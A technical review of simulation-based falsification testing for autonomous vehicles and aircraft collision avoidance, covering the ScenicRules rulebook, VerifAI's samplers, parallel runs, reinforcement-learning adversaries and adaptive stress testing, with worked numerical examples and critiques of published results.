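*ScenicRules*, by researchers at Berkeley and Iowa State University, combines a rulebook for driving with a set of Scenic programs for testing it. It collects 19 objectives from earlier work and gives each a violation score, which is positive when a run violates the objective.

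| Subject | Objectives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions (2) | With vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists; with vehicles | Kinetic energy that the ego loses, plus what the person gains or the other vehicle loses |
| Position on the road (2) | Stay in the drivable area; stay on the correct side | Area outside plus squared distance at the worst moment; area on the wrong side, added up over time |
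| Time to collision (2) | With vulnerable road users; with vehicles | Largest shortfall from a required time |
| Reaction (1) | Slow down when approaching a vulnerable road user too fast | How far the braking falls short |
| Clearance (5) | From vulnerable road users on and off the road; from vehicles in front, left and right | Largest shortfall from a required distance |
| Speed limit (1) | Stay below it | Square of the greatest excess |
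| Lane (2) | Stay in the lane; stay near its centre | Time steps outside the lane; distance from the centre line, added up over time |
| Progress (1) | Reach the target area | How close the ego gets to it, as area outside plus squared distance |
| Comfort (3) | Avoid jerks, hard acceleration or braking, and hard cornering | Amounts added up over time |

The printed score for time to collision with vehicles repeats the formula for the reaction rule, probably by mistake. The entry above is based on the assumption that this score should match the one for vulnerable road users.

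There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to order 19 rules, too many to compare, so the group sorted the rules into seven sets and ranked the sets to form a hierarchical rulebook. In the baseline order, safety-critical rules come first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as clearance, social interpretability (driving in a way that others can predict), precautionary measures, progress and passenger comfort. Within a set, the rules can have equal rank, or those that protect vulnerable road users can come first. Users can change the order of the sets for a particular situation. For example, progress may outrank road compliance for an ambulance on duty, and precautionary measures become more important for a car with weak brakes.

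### Do people agree with the ranking?

To check this order, the group used the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which has 92 traffic situations with several possible trajectories for each. Annotators chose the trajectory they preferred from each pair they were shown, and a statistical model combined their votes into a consensus for each pair. The hierarchical rulebook matched the consensus on 80.9% of pairs.

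An earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree reached 78.4%, and two machine-learning models trained on such comparisons reached 79.1% and 82.3%. These results vary by about two percentage points between test splits, so the rulebook did about as well as the trained models without being fitted to the data. Perfect agreement is unrealistic, because the median annotator agreed with the consensus only about 84% of the time. The group could not test the rules on progress and comfort with this dataset, so the check covers 15 of the 19 objectives.

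Small changes to a rule's definition had noticeable effects. When the group required only the centre of the ego, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two points. Replacing the largest clearance violation with the sum changed only six pairs.

The group also searched for the best order of the rule sets in each situation by repeatedly swapping two sets whenever this increased agreement with the annotators. Agreement rose to about 86%, but because the orders were chosen to match the labels, part of this gain may come from fitting the preferences in the dataset. One case does point to a gap in the rules. When several pedestrians walked close to the ego, the baseline rulebook favoured swerving to keep clear of them, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused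 the lack of clearance. Separating violations by who caused them, as Censi and colleagues did for collisions, could correct this.

### Choosing the test scenarios

Most of the benchmark's scenarios come from a generator that writes Scenic programs. The user specifies what the ego does and, for each other road user, its type, its manoeuvre and its position relative to the ego. Up to three other road users give over a million combinations. The group studied two set-ups, one with two other cars (1,616 feasible combinations) and one with two cars and a pedestrian (3,232), and selected 100 programs from each.

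To choose programs, it wrote each one as a list, such as [3, A, 1, C, 2]. Here, the ego turns right (3), a car ahead of it (A) drives straight on (1), and a car in the faster lane (C) turns left (2). The distance between two programs is the number of entries that differ, regardless of the order in which they list the other road users. The selection algorithm repeatedly adds the program farthest from all those already chosen.

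After 100 selections, every remaining program differed from its nearest selected one in at most two entries. That can still be a large difference, because each road user other than the ego takes up two entries, so one car can be in a different place and doing something entirely different.

The benchmark also has 27 near-accident scenarios, based on collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes about autonomous vehicles. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds. Its prompt explained how Scenic programs are structured and gave a few examples. People usually had to make only minor corrections to the programs.

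### What two driving agents did wrong

The group tested two agents in the simulator MetaDrive. One is a rule-based planner that follows a given path. The other is a neural network trained to drive by trial and error, using proximal policy optimisation. For each of the 227 scenarios, the sampler chose 30 sets of parameters, such as speeds and braking forces. At about 20 seconds per run, testing both agents takes about 76 hours if the simulations run one at a time.

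The error values in this table are averages on a scale from 0, for a run that breaks no rule, to 1, for a run that breaks all of them.

| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value | Distinct combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| | Neural network | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
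| | Neural network | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
| | Neural network | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| | Neural network | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any rule, including those on clearance and lane position, so the percentages are not crash rates. The error values are more informative. Near-accident scenarios were much harder for the rule-based planner, whose average error with only vehicles present rose from 0.127 in common scenarios to 0.470 in near-accidents. The neural network, however, did better in near-accidents with vulnerable road users than in common scenarios with them.

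The highest error value in any run was 0.999. The group takes such values as evidence that nearly all the rules were broken, but the weights make this doubtful. When only vehicles are present, 14 rules apply, and if these are strictly ranked, a run that broke only the top six would score 0.984. A high value shows that a run broke the most important rules, but gives little information about the others.

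The neural network broke every applicable rule at least once in each of the four groups of scenarios, while the rule-based planner broke all but one in each. Neither agent is a commercial driving system, and the researchers leave tests of more advanced agents to future work. They also report no comparison with random sampling, so the results do not show how much the guided search contributed.

A single program could produce different failures. In one program, the ego drives straight across an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. With some parameter values, the ego failed to yield and hit the other car, breaking the rules on collisions, front clearance and time to collision. With others, it swerved and avoided the crash but left its lane, crossed to the wrong side of the road and drove off the drivable area. A test that checked only for collisions would have missed the second failure.

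## How the next test is chosen

VerifAI can choose the next point in the feature space with any of six samplers. Uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence are passive, meaning they do not use the scores of earlier runs. Simulated annealing, the cross-entropy method, Bayesian optimisation and a bandit sampler use these scores in different ways, so each can miss failures that another would find.

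### The parts of VerifAI

A user first defines the feature space, either with a Scenic program or directly in Python. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* defines one in Python for the cone test, with ten continuous quantities and three that each take one of five values. The continuous ones include the ego's cruising speed and reaction time, and the broken-down car's rotation and colour (three numbers).

The user then picks a sampler and supplies a monitor, which can be a Python function or a formula in metric temporal logic. A threshold determines which scores count as violations. The example sets it at 0.5, which works for a monitor that returns true or false, because Python treats these as 1 and 0. If the monitor returns a robustness value instead, the threshold should be 0, because a threshold of 0.5 would also count narrow passes as failures.

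VerifAI records violations in an error table and analyzes them in two ways. For features without a natural order, such as a car's model, it lists the values that recur most often. For ordered features such as speed and distance, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failures vary most. If cars crash at low speed with a short gap and at high speed with a long gap, the main direction runs diagonally, which shows the two features matter together.

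The table can mislead when an active sampler has filled it. If the sampler took 80% of its points from one speed range, most failures will probably lie in that range even if the car fails equally often at every speed. To check this, an engineer needs the passing runs too, but the example configuration does not save them.

The same loop can also search for good designs. Dreossi and colleagues wanted training settings that would let a neural network drive a simulated car up a steep hill. They reversed the sign of the score, so each "counterexample" was a setting that worked, and then used principal component analysis to find which settings mattered most.

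### Random points and Halton sequences

Uniform random sampling needs only the feature space and draws each point independently. If a share $p$ of the space leads to failure, the chance that $n$ runs include at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1\%$ and 100 runs, this is 63%. This chance does not depend on the number of features, so random sampling works as well with many features as with few, provided that failures fill the same share of the space. But the points cluster and leave gaps by chance, and finding a failure does not affect where the next point lands.

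The Halton sequence uses a fixed rule to spread points more evenly. The first coordinate of point number $n$ is $n$ written in base 2, with its digits reversed and placed after the binary point. For example, 3 is 11 in base 2, which gives 0.11, or $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$. The second coordinate is computed the same way in base 3, and each further coordinate uses the next prime number. The last column shows the points scaled to the ranges in the parked-car program, where the gap to the curb is between 0.25 and 1 m and the trigger distance is between 10 and 20 m.

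| $n$ | In base 2 | In base 3 | Point | Gap and trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/3) | 0.63 m, 13.3 m |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | (1/4, 2/3) | 0.44 m, 16.7 m |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | (3/4, 1/9) | 0.81 m, 11.1 m |
| 4 | 100 | 11 | (1/8, 4/9) | 0.34 m, 14.4 m |

Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how well a set of points covers a space. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains none of the points. Discrepancy compares the share of the points in a region with that region's share of the volume, and the star discrepancy is the largest such difference over all regions. Three of the four points above have a second coordinate below 1/2, but that region is only half of the square, so the star discrepancy is at least 0.25. It shrinks as the sequence continues.

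With many features, the first points of a Halton sequence cover the space poorly. The ninth and tenth of the cone test's continuous quantities would use the primes 23 and 29. For the first 22 points, their coordinates are $n/23$ and $n/29$, so they rise together, and a search that short would never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing moves through the feature space in small random steps and usually prefers lower scores. It needs a score function $c$, a rule for proposing a nearby point and a parameter $\beta$. Corso and colleagues give the basic version:

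1. Start at a random point $x$.
2. Propose a point $x'$ near $x$, for example by adding normally distributed noise, and simulate it.
3. If the run violates the specification, return it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, move to $x'$ with probability $\exp(-\beta\,(c(x') - c(x)))$, or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the current point scores 3. The search always accepts a proposal that scores 2.4. If a proposal scores 4, the search accepts it with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%, when $\beta = 1$, and with probability 5% when $\beta = 3$. These occasional moves to safer points let the search leave a point that scores lower than its neighbors but is not a failure. A typical choice is to adjust $\beta$ until the search accepts about half of its proposals.

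If $\beta$ is too high, the search can stay stuck in one area, and if it is too low, the scores hardly affect the path. Where the score is flat, the search accepts every proposal and moves at random. Proposals can also fall outside the allowed ranges. One remedy is to pick a random direction, work out how far the search can move that way without breaking a constraint, and draw a step of at most that length.

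In their 2019 paper, Dreossi and colleagues list simulated annealing as passive without giving a reason. This contradicts their definition of a passive sampler, because step 4 compares two scores. VerifAI's documentation page *Search Techniques* lists it as active.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method adjusts a probability distribution so that it produces failures more often. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as a form of importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they naturally occur. An ideal distribution for falsification would produce only failures, but nobody knows it in advance. The method therefore searches a simple family of distributions for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal.

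VerifAI's version divides the range of each feature into equal buckets and gives each bucket a probability. To choose a value, the sampler picks a bucket according to these probabilities and then a random point inside it. After a failure, it shifts probability towards the bucket that the failing value came from. A smoothed update keeps most of the old distribution:

$$p_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,p_j + \alpha\, e_j,$$

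where $e_j$ is 1 for the failing bucket and 0 for the others. The online notes *Stochastic optimization* use the same kind of weighted average to update the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.

For example, a trigger distance range of 10 to 20 m can be divided into five 2 m buckets, each with a starting probability of 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a run at 14.6 m fails, the probability of the 14 to 16 m bucket rises to $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$, and the other four fall to 0.18 each. After ten failures in a row from that bucket, its probability is about 0.72 and the others have about 0.07 each.

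This sampler learns nothing from a positive score, so it draws from its starting distribution until the first failure. A car that misses a pedestrian by 10 cm has no more influence on the search than one that misses by 30 m. A tester can make the sampler learn from near misses by setting a stricter requirement, such as a distance of 6 m when the real limit is 5 m.

Early luck also has a lasting effect. Even if two buckets fail equally often, a search that runs long enough with a fixed $\alpha$ ends up drawing almost entirely from one of them, chosen by chance. This happens because each failure makes its own bucket more likely, and nothing in the update evens out the two probabilities.

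The sampler also keeps a separate distribution for each feature, so it cannot represent a failure that depends on a combination of features. For instance, an ego might fail only when a crossing car reaches the junction about two seconds after the light changes. A car 10 m away at 5 m/s would do so, as would one 20 m away at 10 m/s, but not one 10 m away at 10 m/s.

In a simplified version, speed and distance each have five buckets, and a run fails exactly when the two bucket numbers match. Five of the 25 combinations fail, so a randomly sampled run has a 20% chance of failing. The failure rate is also 20% within every speed bucket and every distance bucket, so neither feature predicts failure on its own.

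Suppose the first failure comes from the second bucket of both features. The probability of each of these buckets rises to 0.28, and the chance that the next run fails barely changes, from 20% to $0.28^2 + 4 \times 0.18^2$, or 20.8%. After ten failures in a row from this combination, the next run has a 54% chance of failing, but that failure would almost always come from the same combination. The chance of testing any particular one of the other four failing combinations has fallen from 4% to 0.5%.

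### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next point to simulate. Unlike VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, it uses the exact score of every run, including those that passed. It suits slow simulators, because the calculations between runs take little time compared with a simulation.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each untested point, it gives a predicted score $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ that measures the prediction's uncertainty. A kernel function specifies how strongly the scores at two points are correlated, and this correlation usually weakens with distance. Predictions therefore stay close to the results of nearby runs and become uncertain far from any run.

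An acquisition function uses these two numbers to choose the next point to simulate. One option, the lower confidence bound, picks the point with the smallest $\hat\mu - \kappa\hat\sigma$. A larger $\kappa$ moves the search towards less explored points. Other acquisition functions pick the point most likely to score below the lowest so far, or the point with the largest expected improvement on that score.

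Suppose that, before any runs, the model predicts a score of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 everywhere. A run with a trigger distance of 15 m then scores 1. With a common kernel that gives points a distance $d$ apart a correlation of $\exp(-d^2/8)$, the model's predictions change as follows.

| Trigger distance | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Bound with $\kappa = 1$ | Bound with $\kappa = 3$ |
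|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.41 | −1.47 |
| 19 m | 3.59 | 1.98 | 1.61 | −2.35 |

With $\kappa = 1$, the search picks 16 m, close to the low score it has just found. With $\kappa = 3$, it picks 19 m because so little is known about the scores there. After the simulation, it adds the new score and updates all its predictions.

Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions and many samples. In the example, a run gives a lot of information about trigger distances up to about 2 m away, so five runs cover the range. Covering ten such features as densely would take $5^{10}$ runs, or almost ten million. With any realistic number of runs, most of the space is far from every tested point, and the model's predictions there are little better than at the start. Exact calculations also become slow, because computation time grows roughly with the cube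 of the number of runs.

To reduce these problems, some researchers combine a model of the whole space with local models of promising regions. Others search a smaller space embedded at random in the full one, which works if only a few features have a strong effect. The usual kernels also assume that the score varies smoothly, which is doubtful in traffic, where a car that arrives a moment later may meet a red light.

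### The bandit sampler

VerifAI added a bandit sampler to make the search less sensitive to its first few results. It treats buckets as the slot machines in the multi-armed bandit problem, whereas Zhang and colleagues' bandit method chose between parts of a requirement. Like the cross-entropy sampler, it divides each feature's range into buckets. For each bucket $j$, it then computes an upper confidence bound:

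$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of runs from bucket $j$ that produced a counterexample, $T_j$ is the number of runs from that bucket, and $t$ is the total number of runs so far. The second term is large for buckets that the search has rarely tried. The sampler visits every bucket once. After that, it takes the bucket with the largest $Q_j$, breaking ties at random, and draws a random value inside it.

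Suppose that after 50 runs, bucket A has produced 8 failures in 20 runs and bucket B has produced 1 in 4. Then

$$Q_A = 0.40 + 0.63 = 1.03, \qquad Q_B = 0.25 + 1.40 = 1.65.$$

The sampler picks B even though A has the higher failure rate, because four runs are too few to rule B out. If B keeps failing less often than A, its second term shrinks and the sampler returns to A. If two buckets fail equally often, the sampler keeps testing both, whereas the cross-entropy sampler would eventually settle on one.

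The text and the algorithm in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describe the sampler differently. The sampler picks the bucket that minimises $Q_j$ in the text but the one that maximises it in the algorithm. The second term encourages exploration only if the sampler maximises $Q_j$. The algorithm also uses the raw number of counterexamples where the text uses the proportion. With raw counts, the first term would soon outweigh the second and the sampler would rarely explore.

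The bandit sampler still treats each feature separately. In the example with matching buckets, every bucket has the same failure rate, so the sampler has no basis for favouring any of them and finds failures about as often as random sampling. However, it is less likely than the cross-entropy sampler to abandon four of the five failing combinations. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest analysing how features vary together to decide which ones a sampler should optimise jointly.

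The sampler can also handle several requirements with a rulebook, the priority order described earlier. It records which requirements each run broke and keeps only the most serious combinations found so far. For example, if one run comes too close to car 3 and a later run comes too close to both car 1 and car 3, the later combination is worse. The sampler then deletes the counts for the earlier one and samples more often from the buckets that led to the double violation. If neither of two combinations is worse than the other under the rulebook, it keeps both. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) uses VerifAI, including this sampler, to test the software that predicts what other road users will do.

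### Running simulations in parallel

A simulation can take a minute or more, far longer than any of these samplers needs to choose a point. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore extended VerifAI to run several simulators at once and collect their results in one error table. They tested it in CARLA on seven scenarios based on an NHTSA list of typical pre-crash situations. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and each simulation stopped after about 30 seconds at most. They calculated the speed-up by dividing the number of runs with five simulators by the number with one, averaged over the Halton and cross-entropy samplers.

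| Scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| An oncoming car turns left across the ego's path | 3.96 |
| The ego turns left across the path of an oncoming car | 4.27 |
| The ego overtakes a car and returns to its lane | 3.87 |
| Another car overtakes the ego and returns to its lane | 4.27 |
| The ego tries to overtake, but the other car speeds up and blocks its return | 2.73 |
| A pedestrian steps out and the ego must stop | 3.26 |
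| A pedestrian steps out and both the ego and another car must stop | 5.04 |

The average is about 3.9. A condition in the Scenic program ends some runs early, so the number of runs that fit into 30 minutes varies. This may explain how five simulators achieved a speed-up slightly above five.

Parallel runs help passive samplers more directly than active ones. A Halton sampler can generate its next five points at once. An active sampler with five simulators has to choose a new point while four runs are unfinished, so it has less information than if it ran the same tests one after another.

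With all samplers running in parallel, the cross-entropy sampler found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer and the Halton sampler the fewest. In plots of the tested points, the bandit sampler's choices were more varied than the cross-entropy sampler's. Viswanadha and colleagues conclude that the bandit sampler balances the number of counterexamples against their diversity.

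The counts are hard to interpret because the tests again required the cars' centres to stay at least 5 m apart, which two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes can violate. In three of the seven scenarios, one car overtakes or tries to overtake another, so a sampler could find counterexamples there without finding anything dangerous.

### Breaking five requirements at once

In a separate experiment, Viswanadha and colleagues placed the ego and five other cars at random positions around a four-way intersection. All of them drove towards it and then went straight or turned. The ego had to stay at least 5 m away from each of the other cars, which gave five requirements. The table shows how many of the five the search broke.

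| Search | One simulator | Five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit sampler, no priorities | 3 | 4 |
| Bandit sampler, all five in a strict order | 4 | 5 |
| Bandit sampler, a partial order | 4 | 5 |
| Cross-entropy sampler, one combined requirement | 0 | not stated |

The combined requirement counted a run as a failure only if the ego vehicle came too close to all five cars. The cross-entropy sampler changes its distribution only after a failure, and without any it kept sampling from its initial distribution. The bandit sampler could use a run that broke one requirement to look for runs that broke two, and so on.

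The comparison therefore shows the benefit of scoring requirements separately more than the benefit of either sampler. A cross-entropy sampler would also have had some guidance if it had counted any single violation as a failure. The experiment used only one scenario program, and Viswanadha and colleagues give no figures for how much the results vary between repeated searches.

### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

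Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, argue that cross-entropy and bandit sampling explore large feature spaces poorly and can settle on a local minimum, a point that scores lower than its neighbours but is not the lowest in the space. The example with matching buckets shows how the cross-entropy sampler can get stuck at one. For bandit sampling, they cite Zhang and colleagues' method, which chooses between requirements, but do not test a bandit sampler themselves.

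A sampler only chooses the numbers in a behaviour that someone has already written, such as when and how hard a car brakes, so it cannot find a manoeuvre outside that template. To avoid templates, Chang and colleagues train a neural network to drive an adversarial car by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

The adversarial car drives in front of several cars that use adaptive cruise control and a standard lane-change model. The attack succeeds if two of the cars behind come closer to each other than a safe distance while the adversarial car itself stays safe. Chang and colleagues write this goal as the formula, so a positive robustness value here means that the attack worked.

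At every step, the network receives 346 numbers, including simulated laser-scanner readings, and sets the car's acceleration and steering. It receives a small reward for speed and forward progress during the run, and a reward at the end that depends on whether the attack succeeded. The training algorithm is soft actor-critic, which suits continuous actions and encourages the network to keep varying them.

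Because training needs many simulated steps, Chang and colleagues also changed the link between Scenic and the learning software so that the simulator starts only once. This raised the number of steps per second by 83% on a small map, 48% on a medium one and 6% on a large one.

They compared their method with cross-entropy sampling in two settings, a platoon in which cars follow each other in a single lane and a multi-lane highway on which they can also change lanes. The figures are averages over four repetitions of 1,000 samples each.

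| Setting | Method | Counterexamples | Time per simulation | Discrepancy | Dispersion | Risk | Divergence from normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 ± 41 | 3.6 s | 0.111 | 0.954 | 0.174 | 1.067 ± 0.767 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 104 ± 49 | 7.3 s | 0.094 | 0.903 | 0.113 | 0.883 ± 0.614 |
| Multi-lane | Cross-entropy | 118 ± 6 | 2.2 s | 0.092 | 0.852 | 0.233 | 0.087 ± 0.150 |
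| | Reinforcement learning | 155 ± 8 | 7.2 s | 0.147 | 0.830 | 0.402 | 0.009 ± 0.171 |

Lower discrepancy and dispersion mean more varied counterexamples. Risk combines the distance between the crashing cars with their braking and speed, and a higher value means a more severe crash. Lower divergence means the adversary drove more like an ordinary car.

The learned adversary found about a third more counterexamples than cross-entropy sampling on the multi-lane highway, and they were more severe. In the platoon scenario, it found only a fifth as many as cross-entropy sampling did. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the scenario is so specific and the template already favours the right behaviour. An adversary in a single lane can do little except brake and accelerate, and a template captures that well.

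Accounting for the time per simulation changes the comparison. If each sample is one simulation, cross-entropy sampling found a counterexample about every 19 seconds on the multi-lane highway and every 7 seconds in the platoon, while the learned adversary found one about every 47 and 70 seconds, respectively. With the same computing time, a tester would therefore have found more counterexamples with cross-entropy sampling in both settings.

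Chang and colleagues also claim that their counterexamples are more realistic. The averages in the last column are consistent with this, but the differences are much smaller than the standard deviations, so the claim is not established by four repetitions. The evidence on variety is also mixed, since the learned adversary had lower discrepancy in the platoon but higher discrepancy on the multi-lane highway.

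### When random sampling is hard to beat

The more often random sampling finds failures, the less a guided search can improve on it. In the right-turn test on Town05, about 21% of runs sampled from fixed distributions broke the rule, so even a sampler that failed every time would have produced less than five times as many counterexamples. If only one run in 10,000 fails, a guided search could find up to 10,000 times as many, but a sampler that updates only after failures needs 10,000 runs on average before its first update. With five simulators and 30 seconds per run, that takes about 17 hours. Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation can use near misses before the first failure, provided that the score changes gradually as runs get closer to failure.

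A small budget also favours simple methods. The lane-keeping example that comes with VerifAI uses only 20 runs. If 10% of them fail, the cross-entropy sampler updates its distribution about twice. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two updates raise a bucket's probability from 0.2 to 0.35 at most, so the sampler behaves almost like a random one.

Few comparisons in this field show how much a guided search gains over random sampling. Chang and colleagues compared their method only with cross-entropy sampling, so it is unclear how many of the 528 counterexamples in the platoon are due to the search and how many to a scenario where crashes are easy to cause. Dreossi and colleagues found 38 failures in 1,000 simulations of a neural network balancing a pole on a cart. They describe the samples as random in one place and as guided by the score in another, so the result cannot serve as a baseline.

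Viswanadha and colleagues found more counterexamples with each of their two guided samplers than with a Halton sequence, which resembles random sampling. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) includes pure random sampling to check that its benchmark problems are hard. If random sampling solves a benchmark quickly, a guided method's success on it is little evidence of the method's quality. The study ran every algorithm ten times on each benchmark because the results depend on chance.

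The ranking also depends on what the tester counts. Counting all counterexamples favours a sampler that finds one failure and then repeats it with small variations, as the cross-entropy sampler does. This can be useful for retraining a neural network on a specific weakness, and Dreossi and colleagues recommend active samplers for generating similar counterexamples and passive ones for diverse sets. For an engineer who wants to know all the ways a car can fail, a better measure is the number of distinct failures found in a given amount of computing time, compared with random sampling given the same time.

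## Search over sequences of actions

VerifAI's samplers choose a few numbers for each run, such as a trigger distance, and a hand-written behaviour determines the actions. Chang and colleagues trained their adversarial car with a second kind of search, which chooses what other road users do at every time step. Such searches can find manoeuvres that no template includes, but they have a far larger space to search.

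Suppose a pedestrian has five choices at each step: carry on, speed up, slow down, turn left or turn right. A run of 50 steps then has $5^{50}$ possible sequences, or about $9 \times 10^{34}$. Simulating a billion of them per second would take almost $3 \times 10^{18}$ years. Random sampling also tends to miss the dangerous sequences, because random choices tend to cancel out. A pedestrian who speeds up and slows down at random ends up roughly where an ordinary one would.

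Corso and colleagues describe two groups of methods, reinforcement learning and path planning, that use the step-by-step structure of a run. Both can drop or favour whole branches at once. If the car has already passed the crosswalk after 20 steps, there is little reason to simulate any of the $5^{30}$ possible continuations.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure instead of just any failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulation and $E$ the set of failure states, they want to solve

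$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{t_\text{end}}} \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_{t_\text{end}} \in E.$$

They turn this into a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Here the agent is an adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the environment that it acts on. The reward is

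$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is zero or a positive constant and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable one.

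Suppose the pedestrian carries on with probability 0.6 at each step and makes a sharp turn with probability 0.05. A collision that needs 48 ordinary steps and 2 sharp turns has a sum of logarithms of −30.5. A collision that needs 45 ordinary steps and 5 sharp turns has a sum of −38.0 and is 1,728 times less probable. But a pedestrian who carries on for all 50 steps and misses the car by 4 m scores −25.5 − 4 = −29.5. With $R_E = 0$, this run would score higher than both collisions, so the designer has to make the gap in reward between a failure and a miss much larger than any likely difference in the logarithms.

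### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied each prototype as a compiled program, so the researchers could restart it and run it forward but could not read or set its internal state. Their search therefore chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and replaying the same seeds from the start recreates the same encounter. But neighbouring seeds lead to unrelated manoeuvres, so finding a good seed does not help the search decide which one to try next.

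They chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. Each iteration has four stages.

1. The search starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node $s$ it takes the disturbance with the highest value of $Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\ln N(s) / N(s,x)}$. $Q$ is the average total reward after that choice, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search has tried $x$ there. As in the bandit sampler, the second term favours choices with few trials.
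2. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds a new node.
3. It finishes the run with random disturbances.
4. It uses the resulting reward to update $Q$ along the whole path.

With a continuous range of disturbances, the search could try a new one at every visit to a node and never go deeper. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new branch only while the node has fewer than $kN^\alpha$ branches, where $N$ is its number of visits. With the values in this study ($k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.85$), a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits.

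The researchers used tree search to look for near mid-air collisions in 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. They drew the starting positions and the pilots' usual manoeuvres from a statistical model based on US radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew when no warning was active. A near mid-air collision meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Tree search found such a collision in 18 encounters. In a separate comparison, ordinary random simulation found none with the same computing time.

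The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a conflict and the search then looked for the worst continuation. In the other 82 encounters, a failure may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this rare problem and was working on it.

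The researchers also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the system ACAS X was meant to replace, and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. Across 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, starting from 10 of those positions. It found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed, starting from 22 positions. This comparison is useful for checking whether a new software version introduces failures that the old one did not have.

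### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car used a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic at a safe distance. The car treated the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and ignored anyone not yet in the road.

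At each step, the adversary set six numbers for every pedestrian: two components of acceleration, and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. It could therefore cause a crash through the pedestrian's movement, sensor noise or both. The expected value of all six was zero, so a typical pedestrian walked straight ahead at constant speed and the sensors made no errors. A collision scored 0. A run that ended without a collision lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. Every other step lost $\log(1 + M)$ points, where $M$ measures how far the six numbers were from their expected values, in standard deviations.

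Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose disturbances based on the current positions and speeds. A higher reward (closer to zero) means a more likely collision.

| Pedestrians | Method | Reward | Reward without sensor noise | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the middle of the lane | Tree search | −131 | −71 | 491 million |
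| | Neural network | −62 | – | 0.8 million |
| One, starting 4 m away | Tree search | −38 | −15 | 1.85 million |
| | Neural network | −1.7 | – | 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | Tree search | −161 | −104 | 1,610 million |
| | Neural network | −52 | – | 1 million |

The network found collisions that were more likely than those found by tree search in all three scenarios. Much of its advantage came from sensor noise, which these crashes didn't require. Tree search draws disturbances at random and can't set the noise to exactly zero, so small errors add up over the run. When the researchers removed that noise from the calculation, the difference in the first scenario shrank from 69 points to 9.

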